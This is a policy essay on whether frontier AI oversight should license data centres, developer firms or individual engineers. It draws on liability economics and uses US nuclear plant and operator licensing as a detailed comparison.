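# Licensing Compute Facilities, Developer Firms or Individual Engineers: Where Frontier AI Oversight Should Attach

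## Licences for places, organisations and people

A licence is permission that someone must hold before an activity starts. The authority that grants it can also refuse it, attach conditions, suspend it or take it away. Governments have long controlled dangerous work by licensing the place where it happens, the organisation that runs it or the people who do it. Some industries need more than one kind of licence. An American nuclear plant, for example, needs a licence, and so does each person at the reactor controls.

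Governments that want to oversee frontier AI (models at or near the highest level of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) face the same choice. A regulator could license the data centres that house the computers, the firms that develop the models, or the engineers who build them. The licensee answers for breaches, so the choice determines whom the regulator inspects and can punish.

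### The permissions behind a hospital

An American hospital typically needs separate permissions for its building, its operator and its doctors, though the details vary by state. Local officials must issue a certificate of occupancy before anyone may use the building. The state licenses the company or charity that runs the hospital, and the state medical board licenses each doctor. Any of these permissions can be withdrawn without revoking the others. The hospital stays open if the board revokes a surgeon's licence, and surgeons who lose their workplace because the operator has lost its licence can still practise elsewhere. A fire inspector can also close a wing without judging the medical care given there.

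*Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a National Governors Association guide for US states, distinguishes three levels of control over workers such as those in the hospital. A licence restricts both the job title and the work, so nobody without one may practise. Certification restricts only the title, so anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the standard may call themselves certified. Registration, the least strict level, requires people to give the state their name, their address and the services they offer before they start, but no proof of training.

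A certificate is in effect a licence if the work may not lawfully go ahead without it. Many states have "certified nurse aides", for example, but the National Governors Association counts their certificate as a licence because nobody may do that job in a federally regulated nursing home without it. A building's certificate of occupancy is a licence for the same reason.

The guide also defines certification as voluntary. Elsewhere the word has a broader meaning: a formal finding, sometimes required by law, that a person or product meets a standard. The broader meaning is more useful for AI because a certification scheme for machine learning engineers could be voluntary or compulsory.

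Because licensing keeps people out of an occupation, some states limit when it can be used. Under Nebraska's code, the criteria are that the work could do enough harm to the public, that practitioners work independently and are hard to supervise, that the law can define the work clearly, and that ordinary people do not mostly do it for themselves. Surgery easily meets these criteria, but training an AI model is a harder case, particularly on the supervision and definition criteria.

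### What triggers a rule, and who owes the duty

Suppose a town requires a fire warden in every building above six storeys. The building's height is the trigger, the measurable fact that brings someone under the rule, and the duty falls on the owner. In AI policy, people often confuse the trigger with the party that bears the duty, and speak of "regulating compute" when they mean a rule that binds companies.

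Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Legislators like to use it as a trigger for regulation because they can measure it. California did so in Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025. According to AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, usually abbreviated as FLOP. Developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million have heavier duties.

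Those duties all fall on the developer. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. The owner of the data centre where the training took place has no duties under these provisions. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval before it starts, so the California law does not create a licensing requirement.

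The same kind of trigger can also have different legal effects in different laws. Bullock and colleagues (2024) compared the compute thresholds in several measures in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as an interim test for general-purpose models, and companies had to report only on models above that threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. Models above it are only presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below it poses one too.

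*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes what triggers a rule from what the rule requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the firm, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But they accept that a statute could keep a compute trigger and still regulate the whole firm, including how it vets staff and guards its technical secrets. People disagree about which trigger would work better over time, but that is a separate question from who should hold a licence.

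### How a frontier model is made and run

Production starts with chips. Frontier developers use specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data centre houses thousands of these chips, with the power supply and cooling they need.

A training run then uses these chips to build the model. The first stage, pretraining, repeatedly adjusts the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Post-training once took about 1 per cent of the computing budget. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put its share at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected it to grow.

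Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model in any suitable building, which is why developers worry about theft.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff use the model before any customer sees it, often to write software and do AI research. A firm could also use a model to trade on financial markets and never sell access to it. The California law treats internal use as separate from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or testing.

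Most leading developers keep a model's weights private and let customers send it requests over the internet, so they can still change or withdraw the model after release. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and then cannot recall the copies, whatever the conditions of their licence.

All of these steps can happen on the same machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for research and development and about half to serve users. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. An inspector who visited a data centre on a random day would probably not find a frontier model in training.

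### Who owns the chips

Some developers own their data centres. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre. A single company can therefore decide who enters the building, what runs on the chips, who may copy the weights and when to release a model. The same company would hold both the facility licence and the developer licence.

When a developer rents a data centre, it shares control with the owner. For example, Anthropic uses a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns. The owner controls the building and the power, and can switch off the chips as a last resort. The developer chooses the data and training methods, runs the safety tests, and decides who gets access to the weights. The owner can see how much computing capacity the developer uses without knowing what the resulting model can do.

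The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the capacity that five leading developers used in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The plausible ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle |
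| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

Google and Meta each own a vast fleet of chips, but their AI labs get only part of it. Google uses the rest for its other products or rents it to customers, including Anthropic, a direct competitor of Google DeepMind.

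Tenants can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The owner and chips at Colossus 1 stayed the same, but the developer using them changed. A regulator that had licensed the site after studying xAI's training practices would have learned very little about Anthropic's.

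### How many firms, buildings and engineers

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at only five to ten. The table lists the five that Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) identifies as having the most computing capacity. The same page also counts the leading Chinese labs as frontier developers, since they compete on capability with fewer chips, so a worldwide count would be somewhat higher.

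Buildings are more numerous. Epoch AI covers 99 large AI data centres, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for their computers. It counts neighbouring buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre, generally if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, so a regulator that licensed individual buildings would count more than 99 at the same sites. The list is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September 2026 that the 86 sites then listed had 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

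Many of these buildings have little to do with the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing what people see on social media. Although there are many sites, ownership of the computing power is highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world total, by Epoch AI's count.

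There is no figure of similar quality for engineers. The leading developers' technical staff almost certainly number in the thousands, but company headcounts mix them with sales and administration, and it is not clear who should count. Someone who designs a training run clearly would, but it is less clear whether someone who maintains the network or prepares the data would. A licensing scheme would have to draw that line before anyone could say how many licences it involved.

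### The case for a register

Outside researchers had to piece together much of this from satellite images, permits and company filings. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should have a legal right to learn the basic facts before they decide on stricter rules. States have long kept registers of land, people, companies and cars, and much other law depends on them. A court cannot easily hear a case against a company that has no registered address, for example. Similarly, a government cannot regulate models it does not know about, and private firms hold most of the knowledge about frontier models.

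The proposal, which Hadfield first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, would require developers that want to deploy their most advanced models in a country to register them. They would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size, the data and computing power used to build it, the tests they ran, and what they know about its abilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test to register. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is legally allowed to work.

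Requiring buyers to check registration makes the scheme stronger than its name suggests. If the government suspended a model's registration, buyers would have to stop using the model, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The government could therefore remove a developer from the market, as it could by revoking a licence, although the developer would not need approval to enter. The scheme would be weakest against a developer that kept a powerful model for its own use, because no buyer would be checking.

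Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, also saw a register as a practical place to start. They thought licences to train models were premature because good practice was immature, agencies lacked expertise, and heavy rules would push developers to build systems that the rules didn't cover. These judgements were about 2023, and at least the state of good practice and agencies' expertise could change.

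New York has since gone part of the way by requiring large frontier developers to register, whereas Hadfield wanted a register of models. Under the final version of the state's RAISE Act, these firms must file a statement with its financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the firm's identity, contact details and, for private companies, ownership. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the starting date as 1 January 2027.

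### Models and uses as targets

A government could go further and license each model, approving it before release or use. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 points in this direction and would require a model to answer a set share of test questions "correctly". A government could also regulate what people do with AI. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have made developers, distributors and many business users write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affect access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. Both approaches have a place, but they do little to settle who should hold the licence. A model cannot apply for approval or pay a fine, so its developer has to do both. Rules on use bind very many businesses, most of which could not detect a flaw that arose in training, and such rules come too late for anything that happens while the developer is still using the model internally.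 For control over training and internal use, the realistic candidates for a licence are the data centre operator, the developer and the engineer.

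## How the choice of licensee changes incentives

A developer, a data centre operator and an engineer could respond differently to the same rule because they differ in what they gain by breaking it and what they can lose. Economists and legal scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly by asking who should be liable for the harm an accident causes. Licences take effect before any accident, but much of the same reasoning applies.

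### The party that can avoid harm most cheaply

American courts often judge carelessness by the Hand test, named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The court has to estimate the cost of the precaution, the size of the harm and its probability itself.

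Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a simpler task for the court. It would decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would pay for the harm even if it had not been careless, a rule called strict liability. The court would not need to know how much care was right, because the party with the best information would have a reason to work that out.

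Which party can prevent a harm at the lowest cost depends on the harm. The developer can probably find flaws in a model's behaviour more cheaply than anyone else, because it chose the training data and runs the tests. But the company that controls physical access to a data centre may be better placed to stop someone from leaving with a copy of the weights. A party's ability to prevent harm cheaply is also of little use if it faces no consequences for failing to do so.

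### When a penalty deters

Skipping a precaution usually saves money or time but raises the chance of punishment. A party that cares only about its average outcome will take the precaution if the added chance of punishment, multiplied by the largest penalty it can bear, exceeds what it would gain by skipping.

In an invented example, a developer can save $20 million by skipping a precaution, but skipping it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster. After a disaster there is a 50 per cent chance that a court would hold the developer liable, and it has $5 billion to lose. The expected penalty for skipping the precaution is 0.01 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $25 million, which is more than the saving, so the developer takes the precaution. The table compares this case with three others, including an engineer who would earn a $200,000 bonus by skipping the same precaution.

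| Who decides, and what is at stake | Gain from skipping | Extra chance of penalty | Largest penalty | Expected penalty | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $5 billion to lose | $20 million | 0.5% | $5 billion | $25 million | Yes |
| Developer whose fine has a cap | $20 million | 0.5% | $1 million | $5,000 | No |
| Engineer with $2 million in wealth | $200,000 | 0.5% | $2 million | $10,000 | No |
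| Engineer who could lose a licence | $200,000 | 20% | $3 million | $600,000 | Yes |

The cap, which is similar to those in some AI laws, removes almost all of the deterrent. Better detection wouldn't restore it, because even a developer certain to pay the fine would spend $1 million to save $20 million.

The engineer's licence is worth $3 million in future earnings, only 1.5 times the engineer's wealth. Inspection matters much more than the size of this loss, because a court can award damages only after a disaster, while an inspector can discover the skipped precaution at any time. A 20 per cent chance of discovery is 40 times the chance of a penalty in the other cases. The effect may be even larger in practice. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite evidence that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one, even when the average penalty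 is the same.

These results depend on the assumed numbers. If the chance that a court held the developer liable fell below 40 per cent, the developer would skip the precaution. The threat of losing a licence also deters an engineer much less if the engineer can find good work without it. Suppose an engineer who lost the licence could replace 80 per cent of the $3 million by working abroad or in an unlicensed job. The loss would then be $600,000, and a 20 per cent chance of it would make the expected loss $120,000, which is less than the bonus.

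### Parties that cannot pay

Even the developer with $5 billion may take too little care. If the disaster would cause $100 billion of harm, an extra percentage point of risk costs society $1 billion on average. Any precaution that removed that extra risk for less than $1 billion would be worthwhile, but the developer would spend no more than $25 million.

Lawyers call someone who can't pay a court's award in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects the care people take to avoid accidents. A party chooses a level of care, x, which determines the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But a party with assets y, worth less than L, can't lose more than y, so under strict liability it minimises x + p(x)y instead if it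 is indifferent to risk. Poorer parties therefore take less care, and the poorest take none.

The same limit affects whether a firm starts a dangerous activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, simply because most of those losses would fall on other people.

One remedy is to make such companies buy insurance. The premium would then reflect all of the expected harm, so a company would build a plant only if it was worth the risk. How insurance affects the company's level of care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check that a plant has a safety device but may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained. A fully insured company would have less reason to train them than a company with its own money at risk.

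Another remedy is to admit only companies with a minimum level of assets, but this can exclude some that should be admitted. A chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage in the worst case but only $100,000 on average, and an owner who could easily pay for the average damage might fail the asset test. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found the same drawbacks in both remedies.

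In his 1986 article, Shavell also considers direct safety regulation, essentially a licence, under which a party must take certain precautions before it may begin. This works on a party with no money, because the party must comply to operate. But the regulator has to know which precautions to require, and the cheapest-avoider test was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. A licensee that complies also pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may still take on projects that are too dangerous. Licensing frontier developers would therefore be a poor reason to abolish their liability.

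### Penalties for employees

If an engineer can't pay for a disaster, the law can make the firm pay instead and rely on it to discipline its staff. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue that whether this is enough depends on whether the state can punish an employee more severely than the firm can.

In their numerical example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. An employee can cut its probability from 4 per cent to 1 per cent by taking care, at a personal cost of $2,000. This is worth doing because it reduces the expected harm by $15,000. The firm is liable for the full harm, but the most it can do to the employee is withhold a wage of about $32,000. Carelessness therefore costs the employee 3 per cent of that wage on average, or roughly $970, which is less than the cost of taking care, so the employee doesn't take care. If the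 state can add a fine of $100,000, the average cost of carelessness rises to about $4,000, and the employee is better off taking care.

The firm benefits as well. It pays higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine, but it saves more because there are fewer accidents. Its expected cost for each unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct the employee's fine from the firm's liability, so that the two together equal the harm. Raising the firm's liability above the harm would not help, because the firm already does all it can to control the employee.

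Withdrawing an engineer's licence also imposes a penalty that an employer cannot. An AI company can dismiss an engineer for skipping a safety test, but a competitor may hire the same person a week later. Imprisonment is more severe and much more costly to society. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat it as a possible second-best option when an individual's limited assets or a legal cap keeps fines too low.

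The case for punishing employees is weaker if the authorities often make mistakes. Someone who fears a wrongful penalty may take excessive precautions or avoid useful work. Polinsky and Shavell would make the firm strictly liable but punish employees only if they fell below a standard of care. An employee who met the standard would then have nothing to fear if the authorities judged correctly. For machine learning engineers, someone would first have to write a standard clear enough for an engineer to know in advance whether a decision met it.

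### Firms that police themselves

A firm can often detect misconduct by its staff more cheaply than the government can, because it can read their messages, review their work and question their colleagues. But Arlen and Kraakman show that strict liability can have "perverse effects". It can discourage a firm from investigating, because an investigation may expose the firm to penalties it would otherwise have escaped.

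Suppose a developer's staff commit ten safety breaches a year and the regulator discovers one. An internal audit would prevent two of the breaches, but its records would lead the regulator to four of the remaining eight. The audit would make the developer safer, but the developer would pay four penalties instead of one, so it would cancel the audit if penalties were its only concern.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend high penalties, with a reduction for firms that monitor their staff and report what they find. In the invented example, the audit would pay for itself only if the reduced penalty was less than a quarter of the full one. Arlen and Kraakman would still make a fully compliant firm pay enough to cover the expected harm, because otherwise it would have too little reason to limit dangerous work. Since 1991, American sentencing guidelines have reduced penalties for companies with compliance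 programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the reductions did not create the right incentives.

They also distinguish monitoring from measures that make misconduct harder, such as locks, screening of new staff and pay that doesn't reward short-term profit. Strict liability usually works well for these measures, because they don't make the firm more likely to have to pay, and the firm knows better than a court which of them will work. Monitoring and reporting are better suited to specific duties, which can conveniently be written into a licence. A developer could then be in breach for failing to keep test records, whether or not anyone had been harmed.

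Loss of the licence is a cruder threat. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties severe enough to destroy a firm can discourage monitoring within professional firms. They discuss the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its prosecution. Similarly, a developer that expected one serious finding to end its business might prefer not to look for problems. A regulator that could also suspend a licence or add conditions would have a better chance of learning about problems.

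### Gatekeepers

The law can also enlist outsiders to help prevent misconduct. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, such as the accountants and lawyers whose help a company needs to commit fraud. In AI, the obvious candidates are the companies that rent out computing power.

A gatekeeper doesn't usually share in all the profits of misconduct, so a smaller penalty may be enough to make it refuse. But this works only if the gatekeeper can recognise the misconduct and the wrongdoer can't find another gatekeeper who will cooperate. If nine accountants refuse to sign false accounts and a tenth agrees, the fraud goes ahead.

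Some gatekeepers also make money from the people they are supposed to stop. Spier and Van Loo (2024) argue that online platforms can have a financial incentive to allow bad actors. They also argue that platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent harm, which weakens the case for shielding them from liability. This conflict of interest could be a serious problem in the market for AI chips, where a single tenant can be worth billions of dollars a year. A data centre owner would be reluctant to cut off such a customer on a suspicion.

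### When a rule on one firm weakens another's efforts

Several companies contribute to the safety of an AI product, and a rule for one of them can change what the others do. In an article for Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, argues that debates about the single best party to hold responsible overlook this.

The argument rests on a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). A "generalist" builds a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both. The firms agree how to share the revenue, then the generalist invests in safety and the specialist adds to it. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost rises with the square of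 its own contribution. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

For example, suppose the firms split the revenue equally and the cost and revenue parameters are all 1. Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The generalist can stop investing, because the specialist will make the whole investment itself rather than abandon the product. The specialist earns 0.245 and spends 0.240, so it barely makes a profit. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product is slightly less safe than without the rule.

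The loss of safety can be larger. With the same equal split, a minimum just above 0.375 would reduce the final safety level by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum will reduce safety whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. But a minimum can do this only if it is below the level the firms would have reached without it. A stricter rule for the specialist cannot reduce safety in this way.

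Regulating both firms can work better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and both firms make more money than without regulation. The firms could not have achieved this by agreement alone, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had promised. This might help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

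The model gives a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of how real companies behave. It assumes that customers pay for safety, that everyone obeys the rules, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone. The last assumption often fails with frontier AI. A company that builds a medical app can do nothing about stolen weights or the developer's internal use of its AI, so for those dangers a rule covering only the app company would be useless rather than harmful.

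The problem could still arise between a developer and a data centre operator where their precautions overlap. If the operator's licence required it to protect model weights, for example, the developer might spend less on its own security. That would be less likely if the developer's licence included the same duty.

### What to ask about each licensee

A regulator choosing among the three licensees needs to know which of them can detect the danger. The developer has test results that a data centre operator usually lacks, and an engineer may know before any manager that a colleague skipped a test. Punishing a party for something it had no practical way of discovering is pointless unless the punishment gives it a reason to start looking.

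Potential licensees also differ in their power to stop a dangerous model. A facility operator can cut the power to a training run, but that doesn't stop a copy of the weights already running elsewhere. The developer can stop the run, change the model or delay its release. An engineer can refuse to take part, which helps only if the employer can't give the job to someone else.

The large companies that own most of the chips can pay far more in damages than any engineer, although the losses from a bad enough disaster could exceed even their assets. A licence gives its holder more to lose, but how much more depends on what the holder could earn without it.

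Finally, a regulator should ask who can leave the jurisdiction. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate defendants who cannot pay from those whom the authorities cannot catch, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. A rich developer is no easier to punish than a poor one if its money and staff are out of reach. Engineers can move abroad fairly easily, and a developer can rent chips in another country. A data centre can't move, but its customers can use one abroad, so a strict licence for the building may only shift training to another country.

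## Nuclear power: separate licences for plants and operators

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 established separate licences for nuclear plants and for the people who operate their controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues both. After a serious breach, the NRC can act against the company, the individual or both.

### The plant licence

A company can get a plant licence by two established routes. Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, it gets a construction permit, builds the plant and then needs an operating licence before it can start the reactor. It could therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant and never get permission to run it. Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, offers a single licence for construction and operation. The company must still show, before it loads any fuel, that the finished plant matches the approved design.

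A "plant licence" authorises a company to operate one particular plant, so the name is slightly misleading. Someone who buys the plant can't run it until the NRC approves a transfer of the licence. In effect, the licence covers both the facility and the organisation. That suits nuclear power because the licensed company normally controls everything that happens on the site, unlike an AI developer in a rented data centre.

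The licence comes with long technical specifications, which state what equipment must work and how long the reactor may run without it. In August 2024, for example, the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas had 72 hours to repair a pump that supplies cooling water in an emergency. The plant asked for more time and got 108 hours, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024.

The company must also correct faults promptly, keep accurate records and prepare for emergencies. The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* (2025) shows that these duties extend to individual pieces of equipment. At Hope Creek in New Jersey, the company had been slow to deal with water in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, some of the loudspeakers for emergency announcements didn't work. The company's duty to train its staff covers electricians, mechanics and others who need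 no licence of their own, according to a copy of the training rule on FindLaw.

The NRC stations resident inspectors full time at operating plants. They can walk into the control room unannounced, and specialists visit to examine particular systems. Even a plant with a good record gets thousands of hours of inspection a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

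The NRC colour-codes inspectors' findings by risk, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. Worse findings bring more inspection. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top performance category and the other five in the second.

### The operator's licence

*Operators' Licenses*, Part 55 of the US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for individuals. It requires an operator's licence for anyone who works a reactor's controls and a senior operator's licence for anyone who directs those people. "Controls" here means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its nuclear reaction. An engineer who decides when to inspect the reactor for cracks and the company's chief executive don't need licences.

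Only the company that will employ a prospective operator can ask the NRC to examine them. The company must show that it needs another operator and certify that the applicant has completed its training. The applicant must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or nuclear reaction, at the real controls or on a simulator that reproduces them.

The written examination samples 14 subjects, from the physics of fission to emergency procedures, and seven more for senior operators. For the operating test, applicants walk through the plant and then usually handle normal and emergency situations on the simulator. They must show they can identify alarms, remove heat from the reactor and work as part of a control room team. Companies may set and mark the written examination themselves, but the NRC must approve the questions first.

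Most applicants pass, partly because companies put forward only people they consider ready. Someone who fails can apply again after two months. The wait rises to six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

An operator's licence lasts six years. Operators need a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year, and a written examination in each training cycle, which can last up to two years. They must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 supervised hours on shift and tour the whole plant before resuming their duties.

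An operator's licence is valid only at the facility named on it. The simulator must match that plant's control room, and for some training it must also model the reactor's latest fuel load. An operator who moves to a similar plant can ask the NRC to waive the examinations, but must still learn the new plant's procedures.

The licence also expires when the operator leaves the company or is dismissed, so it is much less portable than a surgeon's licence.

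The company must keep a minimum number of licensed people on shift, which for a plant with one running reactor is two senior operators and two operators. The NRC adopted minimum staffing levels in 1983 in response to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Mistakes still happen. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes one at the Byron plant in Illinois in October 1993. One senior operator took over the control room so that another could tour the plant, then left to look at an equipment problem. There was no senior operator in the room for about 22 minutes, and the remaining operators didn't notice until a colleague called to speak to the person in charge.

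### What the Three Mile Island inquiry found

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a valve on the plant's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its 1979 report concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, and that their training was greatly deficient. Yet the training met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards, and applicants from the plant had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The examinations did not adequately test what the operators needed to know in this accident.

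The commission also blamed the company, the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC. It found that the company lacked the knowledge and staff to run the plant properly. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made a similar mistake in 1977 after a valve of the same kind stuck open. An engineer at the manufacturer had asked for clearer instructions to operators, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island, a failure that licensing operators could not have fixed.

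### How often the NRC acts

The NRC's more serious measures, which it calls "escalated enforcement actions", include formal notices for significant violations, fines, and orders that change or revoke a licence. The table's 2024 figures come from the NRC, and its 2025 figures come from *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

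| Escalated actions | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 73 | 71 |
| Hospitals, industrial firms and other users of nuclear materials | 54 | 46 |
| Operating reactors | 18 | 23 |
| Violation notices with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Total of those fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Proposed fines for reactor companies | 0 | 0 |

The figures for reactors and materials users include actions against individual workers. Of the 18 reactor actions in 2024, 11 were against individuals and seven were against companies.

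Reactor companies may have committed violations despite the lack of fines, because under the colour system the NRC normally fines a company only when a violation has had actual consequences. It prefers to demand repairs and inspect more often. The NRC regards a large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that most licensees find and correct their own violations. Arlen and Kraakman similarly recommend lower penalties for firms that look for problems, but a lenient regulator could also produce the same figures.

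Counts of violations also depend on how closely inspectors look, so a doubling of the count does not show that reactors have become twice as dangerous. In the NRC's north-eastern region, the average number of less serious violations per reactor rose from 2.73 in 2020 to 5.67 in 2024. The NRC thinks violations rose nationally from 2022 probably because inspectors returned to plants in person after the pandemic.

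The maximum fine is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sold its electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour would take in $960,000 a day, so an order to shut down is a much bigger threat than a fine for a single day's violation.

### Actions against individuals

In 2024, the NRC took 14 escalated actions against individuals. It published details of 13, nine of which involved breaches of the conditions of an operator's licence. Seven of the nine were for returning to licensed work without completing the required steps. One operator, at the Donald C. Cook plant in Michigan, had skipped the plant tour and a review of the procedures for changing shifts, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*. The other two breaches concerned the rules on alcohol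 and drugs.

None of the 14 actions suspended or revoked an operator's licence. The most severe was a three-year ban from NRC-licensed work, for a manager at an industrial inspection firm who had told an employee to take radiographs without a second qualified person present.

The NRC's *2025 Individual Actions* (2025) lists ten more notices, issued by mid-September of that year. At least six went to current or former reactor operators. One operator had worked under the influence of alcohol. Another, at Arkansas Nuclear One, had visited websites unrelated to work hundreds of times while on watch. The NRC also cited the company for this conduct, because its staff had not followed the plant's written procedures.

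Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) describes another case involving both levels, at a plant it does not name. A senior operator had deliberately submitted inaccurate information to the company's system for correcting problems, and another operator had carelessly bypassed steps in a procedure. The company agreed to an order after mediation. The NRC sent violation notices to the two operators, who no longer held their licences by then.

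The NRC can also punish people who never had a licence. Its rules prohibit deliberate misconduct by employees of plants and their contractors. In 2024, it cited the company that runs the Hatch plant in Georgia after a technician falsified records of radiation surveys. Two former employees of Mistras, a contractor, had falsified calibration certificates for equipment used to test nuclear plants. Their criminal sentences included bans from NRC-licensed work, one for two years and the other for five.

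Such bans let a regulator keep a dishonest technician out of an industry without first licensing every technician in it. An individual licence instead lets the regulator check a person's competence before that person can do any harm.

### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, six days after publishing the current version of Part 55, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Operators had been sleeping on duty, particularly on the night shift. The NRC said in the order that plant managers either knew about this and condoned it or should have known.

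All of those operators had passed the NRC's examinations. The plant also had resident inspectors, but the NRC acted after it received an allegation that operators were asleep. An examination can establish that operators know how to run a reactor, but someone else has to make sure they stay alert on duty.

In 1988, the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and more than 30 current and former operators up to about $1,000 each. The shutdown was far more expensive than the fines. At an illustrative price of $40 a megawatt-hour, two 1,000-megawatt reactors would bring in more than the company's fine in a day, and Peach Bottom stayed closed for about two years. The company replaced its senior managers and reorganised its nuclear business before the NRC let the plant restart.

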